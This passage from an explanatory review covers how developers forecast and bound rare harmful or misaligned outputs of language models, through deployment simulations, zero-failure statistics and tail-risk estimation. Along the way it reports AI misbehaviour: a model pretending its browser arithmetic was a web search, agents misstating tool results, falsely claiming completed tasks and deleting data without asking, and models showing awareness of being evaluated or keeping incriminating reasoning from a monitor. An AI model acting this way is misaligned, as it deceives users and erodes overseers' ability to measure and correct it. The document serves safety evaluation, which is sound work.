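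The advantage over Challenging Prompts is also weaker than it first appeared. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in their calculation of the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and fixing it improved them. They also corrected a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which had made the assumption of no change look worse. Williams and colleagues say that the corrected result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05.

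Sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism account for about 97% of the simulation's remaining advantage over Challenging Prompts. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's perfect score on Challenging Prompts led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the simulation predicted 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4. This is good evidence that simulation helps when a test has become too easy. But Challenging Prompts was a weak baseline, since the researchers fitted each category's line to only three models.

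Assuming that the rate will stay the same as the previous model's gives no warning of a problem. It would have missed the threefold rise in misstated tool results, which the simulation predicted almost exactly. The simulation was closer to the real rate than this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer could reasonably investigate when the simulation predicts a large change and rely on the previous model's rate when it predicts little change.

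### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

GPT-5.1 had a new habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, of using its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic during these deployments. They found that an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have detected it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a retrospective test on a single, fairly common behaviour, so it gives little evidence of how many new problems such an audit would miss.

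The method did much worse at forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would do it. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, which would have meant that the problem had nearly disappeared since GPT-5.2. Instead, the rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2 to 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This lets them split the error into two parts:

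forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old traffic / simulated rate on new traffic) × (simulated rate on new traffic / real rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed traffic, because only the conversations differ. The second measures the effect of imperfect simulation, because the conversations are from the same deployment. Suppose the simulated rate is 12 on old traffic and 15 on new traffic, and the real rate is 30. The changed traffic multiplies the forecast by 0.8 and the imperfect simulation by 0.5, so the forecast is 40% of the real rate. The two errors can also cancel out, as they do if the three rates are 20, 10 and 20. The forecast is then exactly right, even though each part is wrong by a factor of two.

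For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the simulation was imperfect mainly because they generated its replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this.

OpenAI considers this good news because software is easier to fix than changes in what users ask. That is plausible for routine updates. But the four models in the study were released within about seven months and did similar jobs, so their users had little reason to change their requests. A model with new tools could attract quite different requests, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would work in that case. They also think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations,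 because failure rates drifted during each deployment.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on things outside the conversation. An agent may read files, run commands and contact other services, and the results may have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous because it could delete data or leak secrets.

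Williams and colleagues instead had another language model produce the tools' responses. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

- the original session, including what the tools returned at the time;
- a copy of the code as it was then, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers tested their simulation method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that was guessing would pick it 50% of the time. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still find signs of simulation.

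Realistic sessions don't guarantee an accurate rate, but there is some evidence that the simulated rates are accurate too. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) provides a better test. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI monitored employees' real use of the model and found increases of similar size.

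The simulation of GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found 34 cases of behaviour at that level of severity or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The gap was about the same after excluding tasks where either model showed such awareness, with 57% fewer cases for Astra, but this can't rule out unexpressed awareness.

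A second difficulty is that OpenAI found these cases by having a monitor read the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI treats the result as extra evidence about risk inside the company, not as a measure of how safe Astra is for customers.

### Forecasts in system cards

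OpenAI has also published forecasts for ChatGPT in its system cards. In April 2026, it forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would violate its harassment policy, but it called the method experimental and said that some estimates had significant biases. By July, when it published the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison between the GPT-5.5 forecasts and the real rates infeasible. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

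The July card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier forecast for GPT-5.5. Most of the difference probably comes from a change in the forecasting method, because OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models with the new version. Like scores on Challenging Prompts, forecasts can't be reliably compared across cards.

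Comparing two simulations can cancel errors common to both. In the earlier study, for example, simulated harassment rates were too low for both GPT-5.2 (37.6 against a real rate of 56.0) and GPT-5.4 (36.5 against 63.4). For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content on average as for GPT-5.5. It found significant changes in two categories: a 40% rise in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

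These predictions are less certain than the word "significant" suggests. OpenAI used a threshold of p = 0.1 for each category and did not adjust for the number of categories. With ten categories and no real changes, this would produce about one false alarm on average.

OpenAI also reports a median simulation error of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. These figures come from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so they exclude any error from changes in traffic. They measure how well OpenAI can reproduce an existing deployment, which is easier than predicting the next one. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this result also needs checking against real traffic because the earlier version badly underestimated that behaviour.

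### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers rarely have recent deployment traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 regenerate the final reply in each conversation, and compared the results with the models' real rates in deployment.

Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, and those based on OpenAI's recent data by 1.75. The WildChat predictions were too unreliable to settle a close comparison between two models, because they correctly identified which would have the lower rate in a category only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

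*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is a wide margin, although the rates themselves ranged over a factor of about 10,000. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, which shows that old conversations can expose a new model's failures.

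WildChat was much worse at predicting agent failures, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have completed a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, because most of those categories are among the six. A few extreme errors may have inflated the 37-fold figure, so it probably doesn't describe a typical agent category. Poor predictions are unsurprising because WildChat has few conversations involving agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

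Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. That makes sense, because a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

OpenAI researchers ran all of these checks on OpenAI's models. WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT, so the dataset may predict failures of those models better than failures of Claude or Gemini. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test public datasets against their own deployment traffic, which would show whether outsiders can use WildChat to compare models from different companies.

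## What a test with no observed harm can establish

Most test sets are far smaller than OpenAI's samples of traffic, and a model may produce no violating responses on them, as GPT-5.4 did on the Challenging Prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. A result of zero rules out rates above some limit, which falls as the number of prompts grows, but the true rate may still be above zero.

### The rule of three

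Suppose a model's true harmful-output rate on the test's prompt distribution is p, and its n responses are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Each response is acceptable with probability 1 − p, so

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

A model with a true harmful-output rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of producing no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench.

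To find an upper bound, a tester looks for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. For 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

The 95% confidence level means that a model with a true rate above 0.57% would show no harm in the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The bound is one-sided, so it is lower than the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval, which is about 3.7/n, or 0.71% here. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula partly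 because it lets researchers choose another confidence level. At 99%, the one-sided bound rises to 0.88%.

The table shows how many prompts a tester needs to make a clean result unlikely at a given true rate.

| True rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance of no failures below 5% | Prompts needed to bring it below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 459 |
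| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Doctors have long had to interpret trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In a test of an AI model, thoroughness corresponds to the grader's sensitivity, the share of violations it catches. If a grader catches only half of all violations, a test of 520 responses with no flags leaves an upper bound of about 1.15% on the violation rate, twice the bound for a grader that catches every violation.

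The bound is per response, so a user's risk also grows with the number of prompts they send. At a rate of 0.57%, a user who sends 100 similar prompts has a 44% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

The formula also assumes one planned test. If a model's true harmful-output rate is 0.1%, a tester who draws a new set of 520 prompts for each test has a 93% chance of getting at least one set with no harmful outputs in three tries. Publishing only that set's results would be misleading, even though they were correct.

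### Comparing two models

It takes far more prompts to show that one model is safer than another than to put a limit on one model's rate. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, and each model answers its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, this gives about 3,700 prompts, as Kaur calculates. A two-sided test needs about 4,670. Even with 3,700 prompts in each group, the comparison is between only about 37 expected failures and 18, and either count could easily be off by several.

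If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench's 520 prompts, that is good evidence that its harmful-output rate is below 1%. But a developer that cuts the rate from 1% to 0.5% will usually be unable to show it on AdvBench or on HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. In Kaur's simulations, a test of AdvBench's size detected that fall only 23% of the time, and one of HarmBench's size detected it 19% of the time.

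Testers need fewer prompts if they give both models the same ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, includes a power calculation that accounts for prompts that are hard for both models. In the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails, about 1,300 prompts are enough to detect the same fall in the harmful-output rate.

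Observing no failures can make a comparison between models look more decisive than it is. Suppose an old model fails 3 of 520 tests and a new one fails none. The observed rate has fallen by 100%, but if the models were equally safe, all three failures would come from the old model about one time in eight. If there were 20 failures instead of three, the chance that all of them would come from the old model would be about one in a million. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* makes the same point about clinical trials, where no events in one group can be clear evidence of a difference if the other group had a moderate number.

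### Related prompts and repeated samples

All these calculations assume independent responses, but near-duplicate prompts tend to produce correlated ones. The earlier formula for groups of rewordings divides the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Statisticians call this divisor the design effect and the result the effective sample size. The divisor includes (m − 1)ρ because each response partly repeats the m − 1 others in its group. In groups of 25, a correlation of just 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4, so 520 responses carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

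A result of zero harmful outputs can be even weaker evidence of safety when prompts are clustered. Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 groups of ten, and a model fails on either every prompt in a group or none of them. A model with a true harmful-output rate of 1% would then have a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs, compared with 0.5% if failures were independent. The upper bound on the true rate would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

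Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula when the correlation is weaker. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, that shortcut gives an AI model with a 1% failure rate a 6.4% chance of showing no failures. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups, gives 2.6%.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that accounts for related questions, and the evalci software resamples whole groups instead of single responses. Both methods give an error of zero when every score is the same, so neither helps when a test finds no failures. A tester also can't estimate ρ from such a test and has to use other data, such as an earlier model's failures on the same prompts.

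Sampling the same prompt repeatedly creates the same problem. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 responses to 120 prompts, an average of 20 per prompt. It reports a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt and an effective sample size of 407. More responses per prompt would hardly have helped, because as their number grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by the correlation, which is about 465 here.

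The loss varies widely between tasks. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, 13 repeats of each task gave design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, so at the upper end the 13 repeats provided barely more information than a single run.

### Four cases in 328

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how the choice of unit can obscure a result. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts and that Claude 2 gave a harmful response in four cases. This sounds like 1.2% of responses were harmful.

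According to Kaur, Anthropic also states in the card that it sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The four cases were prompts where Anthropic judged Claude 2's output more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%.

Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't report how many of the test responses were harmful. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. If it judged the five together, the other 324 prompts could also have produced some harmful responses. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses were bad in one of the four cases, so the failures were clustered. Five samples are also too few to show that a prompt is safe. A prompt with a 20% chance of eliciting a harmful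 response each time would give five acceptable responses about a third of the time.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

In a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, Kaur also considers how far a test result should change someone's mind. She compares two harmful-output rates, one half the other, and calculates how likely each result would be under each rate. The ratio of these likelihoods is the factor by which the result should change the odds between the two rates.

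For a clean result, with a higher rate of p, the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

For exactly one failure, it is

Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1)

The factor of 2 appears because a response is twice as likely to be harmful under the higher rate. A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate. The table converts the ratios for 520 prompts to odds.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
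|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower | 6.8 to 1 for the lower |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower | 1.8 to 1 for the lower |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 to 1 for the lower | 1.2 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower | 1.5 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower | 1.9 to 1 for the higher |

From these ratios, Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker below that. She calculates that when that rate is 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, measured by the logarithm of the ratio.

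Her figures follow from her formulas, but the 1.4 can mislead because it compares two results that are both evidence of safety. At a rate of 1%, a tester expects about five failures in 520 prompts, so even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. One failure is evidence of danger only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety than one failure is of danger only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

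The result also depends on comparing a rate with half that rate. If the rates compared are instead 0.1% and 0.001%, one failure in 520 favours the higher rate by about 60 to 1, while no failures in 520 favours the lower rate by only 1.7 to 1.

Both calculations concern how often a model fails, not whether it can produce a certain harmful output at all. One failure that testers can reproduce nearly proves that it can, but if the harm is rare, a test that finds no failures is almost no evidence that it can't. Kaur treats these as separate questions and warns against mixing the two kinds of ratio.

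The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should require enough prompts that seeing no harmful outputs shifts the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. At 0.001% it takes about 921,000, well over the 100,000 independent trials that Kaur assumes are feasible. That limit is a guess about budgets. OpenAI graded about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 alone, although an automated grader's false alarms would make a count of zero unlikely in a sample that large.

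### Fewer trials that discriminate better

Kaur's argument also covers skilled attackers, who may need far fewer trials. What matters is how often an attack succeeds against an unsafe model (q₁) compared with an acceptable one (q₀). If the attack fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose a team of experts trying to elicit harmful output would succeed with 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Their failure would then be nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 harmless responses to provide equally strong evidence, if unsafe models produced harmful output 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%.

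A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough by itself. If the team succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns would favour safety by only 7.6 to 1. A caption in Kaur's paper says this case and the selective attack differ by two orders of magnitude, but her table gives them nearly equal evidence, 2.92 bits for the five campaigns and 3.17 for the selective attack. Per campaign, the selective attack provides about five times as much.

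These success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Testers can estimate q₁ by attacking a model they know to be unsafe, but the estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the attack as a test and behaves better. Estimating q₀ is harder, because testers need models they have good reason to consider acceptable.

An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial rather than 100 independent ones. A second trial requires a different expert or a fresh attempt.

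*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the unit can matter for AI agents. In its example, a dangerous task has four stages, and testers start the agent at each stage ten times. The agent fails every time. The paper then calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps its progress, because it then doesn't need four successes in a row. Both figures come from the same 40 failures, so a tester has to know how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in deployment than in the test.

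### What to report with a zero

Kaur reviewed nine documents that AI developers published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none of the documents reported how strongly the trials were related.

To make a zero interpretable, a report needs to state:

- the hazard category, the written policy, and the system tested, including its filters;
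- what counts as one trial, how many there were, and how many failed in the same unit;
- the number of responses per prompt, how the prompts are grouped, and a correlation or a worst case;
- the grader's sensitivity on human-labelled responses;
- an upper bound with its confidence level, and for comparisons, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect;
- for attacks by experts, their success rates against known unsafe and acceptable models;
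- whether the tester fixed the sample size and stopping rule in advance, and the results of any other runs;
- how the prompts relate to real use, since the bound covers only the distribution they came from.

For a fraud test, the main entry could read: "The grader found no violations in the responses to 520 prompts, one response each, in 52 groups of ten prompts. The grader catches 90% of violations. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.64% if the prompts are independent, and about 5.6% if each group passes or fails as a whole."

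## Estimating harms too rare to observe

A test with no failures rules out only rates above roughly three divided by the number of responses. Much rarer failures can still matter once a product has many users. Suppose a chatbot answers a million prompts a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful response. That makes one harmful response a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is

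1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The chance is below 100% because some days have two or more harmful responses and others have none. Over a week, it is 99.9%.

People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). If one response in a million is harmful, two billion prompts a day lead to 2,000 harmful responses. Showing directly that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million responses without a harmful one, more than even OpenAI's deployment simulations have used. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare harms from much smaller samples. These methods all rely on assumptions about failures that don't appear in the sample.

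### Two models with the same rate

A prompt's elicitation probability is its chance of getting a harmful response in one try. The harmful-output rate is the average of this probability over the prompt distribution. Models with the same rate can fail in very different ways.

Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, while model B has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on every prompt. Both have a harmful-output rate of 0.01%.

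| Chance of seeing at least one failure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, one response each | 63% | 63% |
| 100 prompts, 100 responses each | 1% | 63% |
| One random prompt, 10,000 responses | 0.01% | 63% |

Anyone who finds one of A's weak prompts can get a harmful response every time and can share the prompt. No prompt works reliably on B, but a user who keeps retrying any prompt can eventually get a harmful response.

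Real models fall in between. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They collected one response to each request with randomness switched off, then 10,000 with it on.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one sample | Requests with at least one, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
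| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe with one sample per request but not with 10,000. Some of the increase in flagged requests may come from errors by the automated grader. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful response. Olmo's figure is below 63%, which suggests that the grader made this error less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

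### Repeating the same prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) presents APST, a test that samples responses to the same prompt repeatedly. It borrows from engineers who stress a component to make it fail sooner. Broadwater tested four models on 90 AirBench prompts, five from each of 18 hazard categories, and collected 100 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Temperature controls how much a model's responses vary.

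A language model then labelled each response. The expected number of incidents depends heavily on which labels count as failures, as these results at a temperature of 0 show.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 | GPT-OSS 20B, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

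Gemma often failed to refuse explicitly but produced no gibberish, while about 6% of GPT-OSS's responses were gibberish. The "no explicit refusal" label is strict, covering even a safe, academic discussion of a harmful request if the model never says that it won't help. A company worried about dangerous instructions would use the first row, and one worried about broken replies would use the last row.

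These rates apply only to prompts like AirBench's. They are also less precise than rates from 9,000 independent responses per model would be, because responses to the same prompt vary little at a temperature of 0. If all 100 responses to each prompt agreed, the standard error of Gemma's 5.4% would be about 2.4 percentage points.

Broadwater argues that testing with few samples hides these risks. With three responses per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. Under the same scoring rule, the labels from the 100-sample run would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. The number of samples doesn't explain these gaps, because taking more samples makes an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The gaps are also too large to be due to chance, so the two runs probably differed in grading or set-up. Repeated sampling does reveal prompts that fail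 only occasionally, which three samples would often miss.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

APST can measure failure rates of a few percent, but reaching one in a million by repetition alone would be very expensive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use the most dangerous prompts in a small test to forecast the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment. Their method has five steps:

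1. **Estimate.** Draw a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. **Transform.** Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher p always gives a higher score, so the prompts stay in the same order.
3. **Rank.** For each prompt, find S, the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. The top prompt of 1,000 has S = 1/1,000.
4. **Fit.** Draw the best straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through the ten highest scores.
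5. **Extrapolate.** Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. For a wide range of distributions, the extreme tail approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to only the ten highest scores because typical prompts may follow a different pattern from the worst ones.

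If the ten worst prompts in a test of 1,000 lie on a line that runs from an elicitation probability of one in a million to one in 10,000, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds about 0.41 to the score.

| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
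| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

With one response per prompt, the test would almost certainly show no failures. But the developer should expect a deployment of 100,000 prompts to include a prompt that fails about once in 60 tries.

The first step is hard because measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling takes millions of responses. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence in advance and calculating the probability that the model would produce it. This takes a single run of the model, but it leaves out every other wording that gives the same information.

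### How good the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

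The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders, a factor of about 3,000. A developer with a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response in the whole deployment:

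1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

This is closer to what a developer needs to know, because many small risks can add up even when no prompt is especially dangerous, as with model B. Forecasts based on 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of using a fixed sentence. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

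The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool, so their results don't show how well the method works when users' requests change. They tested 2024 versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and later safety training may have changed the shape of the tail. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale.

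Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast on 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They used 30% of the prompts to predict the worst elicitation probabilities in the rest, and the predictions were close. But a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both groups, which makes the task much easier than predicting how a model will respond to new requests.

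### Oversampling failures and reweighting them

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test, then corrects the estimate for this. Let p(x) be the true probability of a case x and q(x) its probability in the test. Each harmful case counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is the sum of these values divided by the total number of cases tested. Pinterest samples risky items on the same principle.

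Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is about drug doses. The model answers 2% of those harmfully and never fails on anything else, so its harmful-output rate is 2 per 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would produce no harmful outputs about 82% of the time.

A tester could instead devote half of the 10,000 prompts to drug doses. About 100 of those 5,000 would get harmful responses. Drug-dose prompts are 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500. The estimate is (100/500)/10,000, or 2 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 10% of that figure. An ordinary sample would need about five million prompts to be as precise.

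This works because the tester knew where the failures were. If the model also fails on 1 in 50,000 of the other prompts, the true rate rises to about 4 per 100,000. The test includes only 5,000 of those prompts, so about 90% of the time it finds none of the new failures and still gives an estimate of about 2 per 100,000. When it finds one, that failure has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 22 per 100,000. Almost every individual estimate would be badly wrong, even though the average over many tests would be right.

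### Tests on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling against known probabilities. They estimated how often random text would make tiny language models, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They measured these with about 4.3 billion runs of each model on each kind of text, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

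"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two kinds of importance sampling. The token-by-token method calculates which input tokens make the target output more likely and samples those more often, treating each position separately. The random-walk method changes one token at a time but scores the whole input, so it can find tokens that make the target output more likely only in combination.

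Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs instead of searching for failures. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token.

The table converts the squared errors reported by Wu and Hilton into typical error factors. A factor of 5 means an estimate is typically five times too high or too low.

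| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, but these errors are probably lower than a tester would get in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester in a real deployment wouldn't know those probabilities. They also argue that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, which may be acceptable in an audit for catastrophic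 risks but wasteful where false alarms are a serious problem.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for failures. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code derived from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. Yet the code's probability is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if they were random. It is not known whether harmful behaviour in large models is ever this hard to find, and a one-token output is very different from a harmful conversation.

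### Tests on harmful responses

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on full responses. They kept the prompt fixed and estimated its elicitation probability with an altered copy of the model:

1. They changed the copy's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse.
2. They sampled responses from the copy and had a grader label them.
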